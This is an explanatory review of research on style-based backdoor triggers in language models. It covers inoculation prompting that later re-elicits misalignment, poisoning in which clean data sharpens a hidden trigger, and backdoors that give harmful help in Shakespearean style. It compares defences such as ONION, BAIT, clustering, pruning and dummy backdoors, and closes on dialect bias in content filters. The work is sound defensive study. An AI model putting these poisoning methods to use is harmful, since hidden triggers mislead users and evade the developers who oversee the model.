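A third test deliberately trained in a formatting trigger, using 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. When a prompt asked for that format, the model identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training almost eliminated this behaviour in most runs. But when the instruction was included in the prompt after training, the rate rose to nearly 100%, much higher than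 in models trained without it. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also triggered the behaviour in some models.

The evidence for some of the related triggers is weaker. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced the persona in up to 90% of answers from some inoculated models and none from others, but it also raised the rate in models without inoculation from 31% to 69%, so it may simply encourage role-play. When models were inoculated with a different instruction, only close paraphrases of that instruction brought the persona back.

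An instruction's meaning is a poor guide to which prompts will trigger unsafe behaviour. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the inoculation instruction contained an invented word, and prompts that negated the instruction often still produced misaligned behaviour. The effect's strength varied widely between training runs.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether a model's hidden states could better predict which prompts bring back misalignment. Their inoculated seven-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the original instruction. For other system prompts, the researchers compared the model's hidden states just before it answered with those from the inoculated training examples. This similarity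 had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how strongly each prompt brought back the misalignment. The similarity of the prompts' texts, measured with a separate embedding model, had a correlation of 0.67. This suggests that a prompt can act as a trigger because the model represents it like the training prompt, even if a reader sees little resemblance. The evidence is only correlational, since the researchers did not change the hidden states to see whether the behaviour changed too.

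### The model's own answers and reasoning

In most of these experiments, the model learned from answers written by another model or a person, but reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers, called on-policy data. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by fine-tuning models on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation instruction that asked for wrong answers. They then restored the instruction and asked their usual eight questions, which are not trivia.

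| Model | Source of the training answers | Misaligned with the instruction restored |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Another model | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 itself | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model, without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model, with its reasoning deleted | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model, with its reasoning included | 3.1% |

Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers roughly halved its misalignment rate, and related instructions no longer triggered any misalignment. This comparison rests on one training run for each data source. In a similar test of two other models, training on their own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

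Reasoning traces, the working a model writes before its answer, also helped. They may supply a harmless explanation for a wrong answer, such as the user having asked for one as a game. But most of DeepSeek's improvement, from 18.4% to 6.3%, occurred even when the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept only the final answers and empty markers. The reasoning accounts for the further drop to 3.1%.

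Harmless instructions do not always work as triggers. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes a repeat of the trivia experiment with Qwen3-32B in which a harmless instruction produced only three misaligned answers out of 721. Dubiński and colleagues also found a low rate for the same model and data.

### Why clean data can sharpen a trigger

In the insecure-code experiments, harmless data confined the misbehaviour to certain prompts. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that harmless data can also create a backdoor from bad examples that have almost no effect by themselves.

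Their main experiment relies on an earlier finding that a model can acquire a trait from the outputs of a copy of itself, even when those outputs don't mention the trait. The researchers told an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for users with other names or none. A model trained on the combined lists answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

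Extra training time does not explain the result. Training on the original 5,000 lists for the same number of steps produced no German, and using 20 times as many of Michael's lists produced at most 4% German. Removing the names from all the prompts eliminated the effect.

Clarke and colleagues explain this through contrast. Every one of Michael's examples contains both the number task and his name, so the model can attribute the German trait to either. The task is a much larger part of the prompt, which makes it the easier choice, but ordinary conversations do not contain the task and the trait therefore never appears. The clean examples have the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the only explanation. Their simplified model of this process gives the share *L* of the trait that appears in conversations mentioning the trigger:

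$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

*n_p* and *n_c* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, *L* is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data. It rises to 0.63 with 5,000 closely matching clean examples and to 0.76 with 100,000. Unrelated clean examples leave it at 0.03, however many there are.

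The formula matches the general shape of the results, but it cannot explain why a smaller Gemma model learned the backdoor without clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples.

The train company could produce the same contrast while trying to improve its data. If all its examples are formal complaints with dismissive answers, the model could link the dismissals to either complaints or formality. Adding complaints in plain English with helpful answers would leave only formality to explain the dismissals.

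The effect also occurred with misaligned behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained the Qwen3 model on examples of cheating on simple tasks, with an inoculation instruction. When all the examples showed cheating, restoring the instruction produced misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When only 20% showed cheating and the rest were the model's own honest answers to similar tasks, the rate was 15.7%, but only 4.5% under a normal system prompt. The researchers used the highest rate from each training run, so the final models may have been somewhat less misaligned.

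The choice of clean data mattered. Replacing the honest answers with general instructions reduced the rate from 15.7% to 9.7%, and replacing them with maths problems reduced it to 6.0%. In another experiment, a simple image classifier was trained to label some digits as 7 when a white patch appeared in one corner. Adding correctly labelled digits without the patch raised the backdoor's success rate on the other digits from 9.8% to 60.5%.

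All these clean examples lacked the trigger. Clean examples that contain it should have the opposite effect, because they contradict the rule the model would otherwise learn. Murray and colleagues reduced false denials by adding questions of the same form with true premises, and SafeStyle applies the same principle to refusals. For the train company, this would mean adding formal complaints with helpful answers.

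Clarke and colleagues used the name Michael as the trigger in most of their experiments and did not test a writing style. Their language models had only four and eight billion parameters. The BadStyle results suggest that style is harder to learn than a name in some models, so the amount of clean data needed to sharpen a style trigger could be quite different. The dialect experiment with bad medical advice combined bad answers in one dialect with good answers in the other, but it had no version that used only the bad answers in AAE.

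These results show that it is difficult to judge a batch of data by reading it. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) generated 6,575 datasets that resemble ordinary training data but cause unexpected behaviour. On a sample of 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers predicted the side effect correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a leading language model. Ye and colleagues also cite a case from a commercial product, in which data meant to teach business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest. Even a perfect prediction for one batch could fail once a developer combines that batch with others. Michael's 5,000 lists, for example, were harmless until they were combined with the clean ones.

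## Finding and removing style triggers

People cannot reliably tell what a batch of data will teach a model, so defenders also use automatic checks. They can screen incoming prompts, screen training data before using it, or scan and repair a finished model. Researchers designed many of these checks for rare-word triggers, and several fail when the trigger is a style.

### Perplexity and out-of-place words

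The simplest check on a prompt measures how predictable its words are. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss *H*, the average surprisal per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=e^{H(x)}$$

A perplexity of 20 means that a text's tokens are on average about as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely options. Inserting "cf" into a short question raises its perplexity, because "cf" is unlikely to appear there in ordinary English. A filter can block prompts whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

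Fluent prose in an unusual style often passes a perplexity filter. When Wei and colleagues measured perplexity with LLaMA-3.1, requests rewritten in step-by-step prose, one of their trigger styles, scored 10.75, compared with 19.12 for the originals. Several other styles also scored lower than the originals. A threshold strict enough to block the step-by-step requests would tend to block ordinary ones first.

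ONION, a defence from 2021, checks one word at a time. It deletes each word in turn and measures how much more predictable the rest becomes:

$$f_i=\mathrm{PPL}(x)-\mathrm{PPL}(x_{-i})$$

Here *x₋ᵢ* is the text without word *i*. Suppose the refund question has a perplexity of 150 with "cf" in front and 40 without it. The score for "cf" is 110, so ONION removes it. In the legal version, deleting "hereby" might lower the perplexity only from 32 to 31, because the words of a legal sentence fit together. The sentence would also still be in legal style after any single deletion.

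Wei and colleagues used ONION to flag any prompt with at least one high-scoring word. The table shows the range of results across two datasets and two models.

| Prompt | Flagged by ONION |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5% to 3% |
| Rare word | 78.5% to 83% |
| Fixed sentence | 8% to 10% |
| Biblical | 0% |
| Legal | 0% to 0.5% |
| Step-by-step | 0% to 1% |
| Poetic | 0% to 6.5% |
| Shakespearean | 0.5% to 6.5% |
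| Informal | 1.5% to 11% |

ONION flagged biblical and legal prompts less often than ordinary ones. It also missed at least 90% of the prompts that had a fixed sentence as the trigger, so style triggers are not the only kind it misses. ONION checks a prompt by deleting one word at a time, so it can miss any trigger that reads as normal English across several words.

In its original form, ONION deletes suspicious words and passes the rest of the prompt to the model. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* reports a test of this on a poisoned Llama 2. The emotional trigger's success rate fell only from 99.55% to 99.45% on general instructions and stayed at 100% on two classification tasks. The success rate of an attack that used two inserted words fell from 90% to 12% on the same general instructions.

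Tests on BERT classifiers gave a similar result. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences on sentiment, hate speech and news datasets. Averaged over the three, ONION cut the success rate of a rare-word trigger from 93% to 12%, but that of a biblical-style trigger only from 85% to 82%. On the sentiment data, ONION also lowered the accuracy of the model with the biblical-style trigger by four percentage points on ordinary reviews, because it sometimes deletes words that matter.

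Zhang and colleagues also tested RAP, which rejects texts whose label stays unusually stable when the defender disturbs the input. A rare-word backdoor can produce this stability because the trigger overrides everything else in the text. RAP reduced the average attack success rate to 64% for the rare-word trigger and 81% for biblical style.

### Rewriting prompts in a neutral style

A company could instead paraphrase every prompt into plain English before the model receives it. This requires no decision about which prompts are suspicious.

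The closest test of this defence is a control experiment from the emotional-tone study. Rewriting the emotional requests to remove the emotion stopped the backdoor every time. The rewriting appeared to change the meaning little, since the poisoned model's answers matched the reference answers about as often for the neutral rewrites as for the original requests. The differences ranged from −2 to +1.5 percentage points, or at most four of the 200 requests per tone.

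In this experiment, the researchers told the rewriting model which feature to remove, but a defender would not know this. A general instruction to write plainly would have to remove legal, biblical and dialect features equally well. Paraphrasing can also leave traces of the original style, as it did with the essays by learners of English, and a backdoor might respond to those traces.

The paraphrase also has its own style. If a defender's rewriting model wrote like ChatGPT, every customer's paraphrased input could trigger the older kind of backdoor keyed to ChatGPT's rewriting.

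A neutral paraphrase can remove useful information. Turning "He be late" into "He is late" changes the meaning. An angry complaint loses the urgency that a support desk might use to prioritise messages. A customer who asks the assistant to correct the spelling in a letter may get nothing corrected, because the paraphrase has already changed the letter. Paraphrasing also keeps any trigger that is part of the request's meaning. In the BrieFool tests, translation into Chinese and back mostly stopped a fixed-word trigger, but not a trigger that was a request for a short answer.

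The company can instead run both versions of a question and compare the replies, which preserves the customer's wording. If the assistant adds a link when it answers the version in legal language but not the plain one, the company can hold the reply for a person to check. This roughly doubles the computation, and differences between two harmless replies would cause some false alarms.

### Clustering the training data

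A check on training data has an advantage over a check on single prompts because it can compare many examples with each other. Poisoned examples share a trigger, so they may be more alike than ordinary ones. A clustering method converts each example into an embedding and groups the ones that are close together. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

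It equals 1 when two embeddings *u* and *v* point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Patronus* that style triggers are easy to catch. The similarity between pairs of texts rewritten in biblical style averaged 0.99 and barely varied. It averaged 0.88 for pairs of clean texts and 0.89 for pairs with an inserted trigger. The biblical rewrites also shared almost no words with the originals.

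Wei and colleagues, by contrast, describe style triggers as natural and hard to detect. The two claims are partly compatible because their input checks examined each prompt separately. A biblical sentence can be fluent and still closely resemble other biblical sentences.

The quality of the rewriting may explain the rest of the disagreement. A similarity of 0.99 suggests that the rewriting removed much of the content along with the original style. After a good rewrite, a review of a comedy should still differ from a review of a war film. Cui and colleagues found that early style-transfer programs preserved meaning poorly, and a program that turns varied reviews into similar stock phrases would produce a tight cluster. A modern language model keeps more of the content, which should spread the examples out. Yang's Standard American English (SAE) rewrites of tweets in African American English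 (AAE), for instance, kept most of the meaning. Testing this explanation would require taking rewrites of the same texts by early programs and modern models, and embedding them all with the same model.

Zhao and colleagues compared the distributions of similarity scores but did not test a detector on style triggers. A large difference in average scores does not show how many poisoned examples a filter would catch or how many innocent ones it would remove. Their measure also needs at least two triggered texts, so a support desk that receives a single ticket written in a biblical style cannot use it unless it already has examples of that style.

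The emotional-tone study tested CUBE, a defence that clusters the training examples within each category and marks suspicious clusters. CUBE found none of the 55 poisoned questions in a question-classification dataset and kept 99.98% of the clean ones. The researchers say it missed the poisoned questions because emotional rewrites overlap with clean text in meaning. But emotional requests form clearly separate clusters in their plots of Llama 2's hidden states.

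CUBE may have failed because the poisoned examples, about 1% of the data, were too few to form a recognisable group. Emotion probably had little to do with it, since in the same test CUBE also found none of the examples poisoned with the phrases "Current year: 2024" or "Discussing OpenAI", and only 16% of those with two inserted words.

The study also reports that CUBE ranked poisoned examples above clean ones no better than chance, with an AUC of 49.99%. That number is the average of the 0% of poisoned examples caught and the 99.98% of clean examples kept, so it adds no information and does not show whether a different threshold would have worked.

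Results may depend on which embedding the defender uses. A style embedding would group the legal examples together, whatever their subject, and the defender could then compare the answers in each group. Suppose the train company has 10,000 examples, of which 100 are in legal prose. If 95 of those 100 have answers with the same link, but only 10 of the other 9,900 do, the defender has found both the trigger and the target output. Legal prose with normal answers, such as a batch of solicitors' letters, would not be flagged. The comparison would also reveal triggers that nobody planted, such as formal complaints that get dismissive answers.

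Grouping the answers alone can be enough when the target output is fixed. The emotional-tone study describes an earlier method, RFTC, that compares the answers with those of a reference model and then groups them. RFTC's developers reported success with syntactic triggers. A similar method would probably find the fixed reply in the emotional-tone study's own attack.

### Scanning a finished model

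A company that downloads a finished model usually has no training data to check. Many scanners try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for an input that makes the model misbehave. Zhao and colleagues' main method does this for words and tokens. It identified at least 98% of the backdoored models in every model family they tested and flagged none of 15 clean models. But it searches a list of possible words, which does not include styles.

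BAIT, a scanner from 2025, searches for the attacker's output instead. It relies on the property that made BadStyle's added sentence easy to finish once the model had begun it. After the first word, a poisoned model gives each following word a high probability, even if the prompt had no trigger. BAIT tries possible first tokens after a set of ordinary prompts and measures how consistently the model continues. In simplified form, the score of a candidate output *y* with *K* tokens is

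$$Q(y)=\frac{1}{|D|\,(K-1)}\sum_{x\in D}\;\sum_{t=2}^{K}p(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

where *D* is the set of ordinary prompts. The inner sum starts at the second token because the trigger mainly affects whether the model produces the first. In a clean model, what follows "Visit" depends on the question, so *Q* is low. In a model trained to add one particular link, the same words tend to follow every time.

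BAIT doesn't need the trigger, so an unusual style doesn't protect the attacker. Wei and colleagues trained 40 models with each type of trigger, ten from each of four base models, and counted how often BAIT recovered the real target.

| Trigger | Models in which BAIT found the target |
|---|---|
| Rare word | 80% |
| Biblical | 82.5% |
| Shakespearean | 87.5% |
| Legal | 92.5% |
| Step-by-step | 92.5% |
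| Poetic | 97.5% |
| Informal | 97.5% |

BAIT even worked on weak backdoors. The trigger based on ChatGPT's rewriting succeeded only 15% of the time in LLaMA-3.1, but BAIT found the target in all ten LLaMA-3.1 models with that trigger.

BAIT can raise false alarms when a clean model has memorised a common text. In a clean LLaMA-3.1, it reported a standard opening line from web pages. An attacker who prepares for BAIT can also lower its detection rate, from an average of 91% to 32% in Wei and colleagues' tests.

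The scanner also depends on the attacker wanting a fixed output. A backdoor that gives dangerous help produces different words for each request, and the stereotyped answers in the AAE experiment also varied, so BAIT would have no repeated sentence to find. Its high scores therefore apply to added links and fixed replies, which a company's staff would also find easiest to recognise.

CleanGen, a related defence, works while the model generates text. It compares the probabilities that the suspect model and a trusted reference model give each new token, and replaces tokens that the suspect model favours much more strongly. The emotional-tone study reports that CleanGen can suppress the study's attack. But the defender needs a clean reference model suited to the same task, and a company that has one might use it instead of the suspect model.

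### Fine-tuning and pruning

Further training on clean data is the simplest repair. In the emotional-tone study, four passes through clean instructions reduced the emotional trigger's success rate from 99.6% to 94.1% in Llama 2 and from 99.3% to 90.4% in Vicuna, a chat model built on Llama. The success rate of the trigger phrase "Current year: 2024" fell further, to 81% in Llama 2 and 75% in Vicuna. Clean training may have had little effect on the emotional trigger because the data contained few angry requests with normal answers, and so few examples that contradicted the rule the model had learned.

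But style triggers do not always outlast fixed phrases. On news classification in Llama 2, the emotional trigger and the fixed phrase both still worked almost 100% of the time after clean training. Results for sentence-structure triggers were even less consistent. Clean training reduced the success rate of one version from 99% to 0.6% in Llama 2, but only to 85% in Vicuna.

Pruning removes parts of a model that ordinary tasks hardly use, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, tested six ways of choosing which attention heads to remove from BERT. One method scores each head *h* in layer *l* by how strongly its parameters affect the loss *L* on clean data:

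$$I_h^{l}=\sum_{\text{batches}}\left\lVert\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{h}^{l}}\right\rVert_2$$

Here *W* is a set of parameters that helps determine which tokens the head responds to. The method removes the lowest-scoring heads a few at a time, stops when accuracy on clean data falls below 85%, and then fine-tunes the remaining model.

The benefits of pruning were small. With ordinary fine-tuning alone, the poisoned model mislabelled 35.4% of negative reviews that carried the style trigger. The best pruning method reduced this to 28.1%, but fine-tuning at a higher learning rate, without pruning, reduced it to 28.2%. When the trigger was a sentence structure, the best pruning method reduced the rate from 41.7% to 31.7%, and the higher learning rate reduced it to 33.4%. The study has no unpoisoned model for comparison, so some of the remaining errors may come from rewriting the reviews rather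 than from a backdoor.

Pruning may work poorly against style triggers because a model also needs to process style in ordinary use. In the Gaperon experiments, even a planted Latin phrase worked partly through attention heads that the model uses for normal French and German. Removing such heads would damage ordinary answers, so a pruning method that preserves accuracy on clean inputs will leave them in place.

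### Training in a known backdoor

Two recent repair methods add a new backdoor to the model. Because the defender chooses its trigger, they can train the new backdoor away, and this training may also weaken the unknown one.

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) first checked whether different backdoors change a model in similar ways. For each trigger, they averaged the difference in hidden states between plain and triggered prompts, the same way the dialect direction was calculated. From the middle layers onwards, the average changes for two triggers of the same type, such as biblical and Shakespearean style, had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For a word trigger and a style trigger, it was often 0.6 to 0.8. All these backdoors made the model answer harmful requests, so some of the similarity may come from the similar outputs.

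In this repair, the defender first trains the model to misbehave when a chosen word appears, then trains it to refuse harmful requests that contain the word. Iwahana and colleagues compared this repair with five others in an eight-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1 model. The table shows the attack success rate after each repair.

| Repair | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
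| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% |
| Pruning | 74.8% | 91.9% | 70.7% |
| Storing parameters less precisely | 82.8% | 87.9% | 68.7% |
| CROW | 75.8% | 90.9% | 76.8% |
| BEEAR | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% |

CROW trains the model to keep its hidden states consistent from one layer to the next. BEEAR searches for changes to the hidden states that produce harmful answers and trains the model to resist them. After every repair in the table, style remained the most successful of the three triggers. BEEAR nearly removed the random-string backdoor, but the model's average helpfulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. The dummy backdoor slightly raised helpfulness in this model but lowered it in Mistral from about 4.6 to 4.0.

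Fine-tuning on refusals is a useful control because it also taught the model to refuse harmful requests, but without a dummy backdoor. It hardly affected the style trigger, so extra refusal training alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

The undefended result also fills a gap, since none of the earlier studies of register triggers trained a chat model to give dangerous help in response to a style. After training on 200 poisoned examples added to 20,000 ordinary ones, the model failed to refuse 92.9% of harmful requests in Shakespearean English, but only 2% of plain ones. The test counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, so some of those answers may have been useless. Shakespearean wording might also weaken refusals in a clean model, which the main results do not measure. However, the repaired model refused most of the same requests, so the wording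 alone did not make refusal impossible.

The repair's main weakness is that the defender must know what the attacker wants the model to do. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove an attacker's backdoor that made it answer harmful requests. A defender could plant several dummies with different aims, but this would take more work and put the model's ordinary abilities at more risk. Iwahana and colleagues used 99 test requests for their main results and did not test the repair against attackers who had prepared for it.

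Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, try to avoid the need to know the attacker's aim. Their method, Locphylax, plants two known triggers that both produce the same harmless sentence. An additional training term pulls the hidden states for the two triggers together:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{inject}}+\alpha L_{\text{cluster}}$$

The first term trains the model to give the harmless sentence after the known triggers and normal answers otherwise. The second measures how far apart the triggered prompts are in the last layer, and α keeps the two terms on a similar scale. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the unknown trigger often joined the same cluster and began to produce the harmless sentence too. The defender then trains the model to give normal answers to prompts with the known triggers.

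In an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, Locphylax reduced the success rate of a rare-word trigger from 88% to 7.5% and that of a fixed-phrase trigger from 100% to zero. A sentence-structure trigger still worked 23% of the time after the repair. Lin and colleagues do not report its success rate before the repair, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Their example of this trigger also changes the request's topic, so it is a poor test of structure alone.

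Another trigger is a passage from Shakespeare, always the same one. The model could be responding to the exact words rather than the style, so Locphylax's good result on this trigger is not evidence that it removes style triggers.

### Guessing the trigger from the data

A defender who has the poisoned training data can try to describe the trigger and train against it. Zhang and colleagues automate this for classifiers. They first train a model on the suspect data and record how its confidence in each example changes. Models tend to learn poisoned examples quickly, so the method takes the 5% of examples with the largest changes and treats their most common label as the attacker's target.

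A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then reads examples with that label and suggests a pattern they might share. It rewrites other examples to fit the pattern, and the defender checks whether the poisoned classifier switches to the target label. The Llama model uses the result to revise its suggestion. Finally, the defender retrains the classifier on the rewritten examples with their correct labels.

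The suggested pattern is described in words, so it can be a style as easily as an inserted string, which is a considerable advantage over scanners that search a vocabulary. The average success rate fell from 85% to 19% for the biblical style trigger and from 93% to 15% for the rare-word trigger. In the hate speech test, biblical style succeeded 11% of the time with repeated revisions and would have succeeded 62% of the time without them, so the first guess was often inadequate.

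The retraining may also correct errors that never came from a backdoor. It trains the classifier on correctly labelled biblical sentences, which should help it classify biblical prose in general. This is useful to a company, but it means that part of the drop in the success rate may not come from removing the backdoor.

Some of the results need caution. Repairing the sentence-structure backdoor on the sentiment data lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews from 91% to 70%. In the hate speech results, the same clean accuracy, 89.54%, appears six times across three defences, which is hard to explain by chance. The sentiment and news results are a safer guide. The success rate of the biblical-style attack fell from 70% to 25% on the sentiment data and from nearly 100% to 20% on the news data.

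Two other defences in this comparison had mixed results. MuScleLoRA, which restricts training so that the model mainly learns the patterns in clean examples, matched the new method on biblical style, averaging 19%, but left sentence structure at 97% on news. BadActs, which moves unusual internal values back into the range found with clean text, left biblical style at 60%.

### Matched-pair audits

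A behavioural audit tests what the model does without examining its parameters or training data. The tester writes a set of ordinary requests, rewrites each one in many styles, checks that the meaning is unchanged, and compares the model's answers. For the train company, one set might contain 200 questions about tickets, each written in plain English and in legal prose.

The auditor could also test a third version of each request, made by turning the legal prose back into plain English. The emotional-tone study's control experiment was similar. If the bad link appears only in answers to the legal version, rewriting in general is not the cause.

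The matching also makes the statistics simple. Pairs in which both answers are good, or both are bad, say nothing about the effect of style. Suppose 14 of the 200 pairs differ, with a bad answer only to the legal version in 12 and only to the plain version in two. If style made no difference, each of the 14 would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a result at least this lopsided in the legal direction would be

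$$P=\frac{\binom{14}{12}+\binom{14}{13}+\binom{14}{14}}{2^{14}}=\frac{106}{16{,}384}\approx 0.6\%$$

An auditor who tests 50 styles should expect a few convincing differences to arise by chance, and should repeat any positive result with new requests.

A strong trigger takes very few prompts to find once the tester tries the right style. If a backdoor activates on a share *a* of the prompts in that style, the number of prompts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

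$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-a)}$$

This gives two prompts when *a* is 90% and 149 when it is 2%, so most of BadStyle's fine-tuned backdoors would show up within a few prompts in the trigger style.

Testers must think of a style before they can test for it. An audit that covers legal, biblical and informal prose may miss a backdoor triggered by the style of recipes or sports commentary. Combinations make the problem worse, since 30 styles can form 435 pairs. The accidental triggers in earlier experiments were even harder to guess. For example, a request for a Python string led to misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming. Automated search tools such as SURF can try many more features than a person would, but they still need a list of features and a description of the bad behaviour to start from.

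A company with access to the training data can reduce this problem by taking its list of styles from that data. It can group the examples with a style embedding, then write test prompts in the style of each group. This also covers triggers that nobody planted, because any style the model learned to treat differently must appear in the data. If the company downloaded the model without its data, it has to guess likely styles and test the kinds of writing its customers use.

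The tester must also recognise the bad behaviour. An added link is easy to notice when two answers are side by side, but slightly worse advice is not. The person or model scoring the answers should not see the prompts, because a prompt's style could influence the score, as may have happened in the AAE experiment. A company should also score enough answers per style to detect a small average difference, which takes far more than two prompts.

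### Results by type of trigger

The table lists the main defences, the access they need and their results. Arrows show attack success rates before and after the defence. The rows come from different experiments, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

| Defence | Access needed | Word triggers | Style triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONION, flagging prompts | Prompts | 78.5% to 83% flagged | 0% to 11% flagged |
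| ONION, deleting words | Prompts | 93% → 12% | Biblical: 85% → 82% |
| Paraphrasing | Prompts | 53% → 12%, by translation and back | Emotional: 93% to 99% → 0%, when told to remove emotion |
| CUBE clustering | Training data | 16% of examples found | Emotional: none found |
| BAIT | Model's token probabilities | Target found in 80% of models | Target found in 82.5% to 97.5% of models |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | Parameters, clean data | Two words: 90% → 74% | Emotional: 99.6% → 94% |
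| Pruning attention heads | Parameters, clean data | Not tested | 35% → 28% |
| Dummy backdoor | Parameters, knowledge of the attacker's aim | 84% → 1% | Shakespearean: 93% → 7% |
| Locphylax | Parameters, clean data | 88% → 7.5% | Sentence structure: 23% after repair, starting rate not reported |
| Guessing the trigger | Training data, parameters | 93% → 15% | Biblical: 85% → 19% |
| Matched-pair audit | Ability to send prompts | Depends on trying the right word | Depends on trying the right style |

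## When defences penalise a dialect

A defence against style triggers can do harm if it flags people for the way they ordinarily write. The train company could block thousands of harmless questions from speakers of African American English (AAE) without ever facing an attack. Researchers have repeatedly measured this bias in content filters. Backdoor detectors may have it too, but that is much less certain because hardly anyone has tested them on dialect.

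### Biased labels

A content filter usually learns from messages that people have labelled harmful or harmless. Training pushes the filter to match these labels, including the wrong ones. If labellers mark harmless AAE messages as offensive more often than harmless messages in Standard American English (SAE), a filter that fits the labels well will repeat the mistake. An accuracy test may not reveal this, because the same people often labelled the test messages.

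*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes two 2019 studies that established a bias against African American English (AAE) in abuse detection. Sap and colleagues found that features of AAE correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in AAE. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained a classifier on each of five tweet datasets, and all five classifiers predicted abuse at substantially higher rates in AAE than in Standard American English.

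Sap and colleagues also found in an experiment that telling labellers a tweet's probable dialect made them significantly less likely to call it offensive. A 2022 study led by Sap found that labellers who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A filter trained on their labels could therefore wrongly flag AAE speakers and miss abuse aimed at them.

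*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found a similar difference when it ran a popular toxicity classifier on 10,000 tweets in each dialect. The average score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for SAE. The design is weak because the tweets were not matched pairs and Ghimire assumed that all of them were harmless, so some of the difference may come from what people were tweeting about.

### Too little dialect in the training data

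Even with perfect labels, a filter may misjudge AAE if its training data contains few harmless examples of it. Sabadin and colleagues point to a 2021 test of four hate-speech detectors. The detectors correctly classified almost all harmless swearing, but only about 18% to 40% of harmless uses of slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. Training data contains many examples of harmless swearing but few of reclaimed slurs in friendly use.

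Dialect text is scarce partly because earlier filters removed it. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used equal numbers of web documents classified as AAE and SAE to test 16 filters that select training text for language models. Thirteen were more likely to remove the AAE documents. The paper also tracked 17 features of AAE grammar in a large web collection, and found that the list of banned words developers had used to clean it made all 17 less frequent.

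The result for the 16 filters depends on a program that guesses a document's dialect, which is often wrong. When AAE speakers read a sample from the same web collection, they found AAE features in only 23% of the texts it had rated at least 90% likely to be AAE. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Some filters may therefore have been removing junk text rather than AAE.

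Quality filters can also favour some groups without reference to dialect. Many use Wikipedia, books and news as examples of good writing. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) reports that one such filter gave higher scores to text by authors from urban areas with larger schools, better-educated residents and more expensive homes.

### Measuring unequal errors

A filter can treat two groups differently by flagging more of one group's harmless messages or by missing more of the harm in them. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that a filter flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of harmful ones. The false-positive gap is the difference between the groups' false-positive rates:

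$$\Delta_{\text{FPR}}=P(\text{flag}\mid\text{harmless},\text{AAE})-P(\text{flag}\mid\text{harmless},\text{SAE})$$

If a filter flags 5% of harmless AAE prompts and 1% of harmless SAE prompts, the gap is four percentage points. A stricter standard, called equalised odds, requires both rates to match:

$$P(\text{flag}\mid y,\text{AAE})=P(\text{flag}\mid y,\text{SAE})\quad\text{for }y\in\{\text{harmless},\text{harmful}\}$$

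The second rate matters because a filter could close the false-positive gap by never flagging messages in AAE, but it would then miss every harmful one. Equalised odds only compares groups, so a filter that wrongly flags half of everyone's messages could satisfy it.

### Image-generator filters in five dialects

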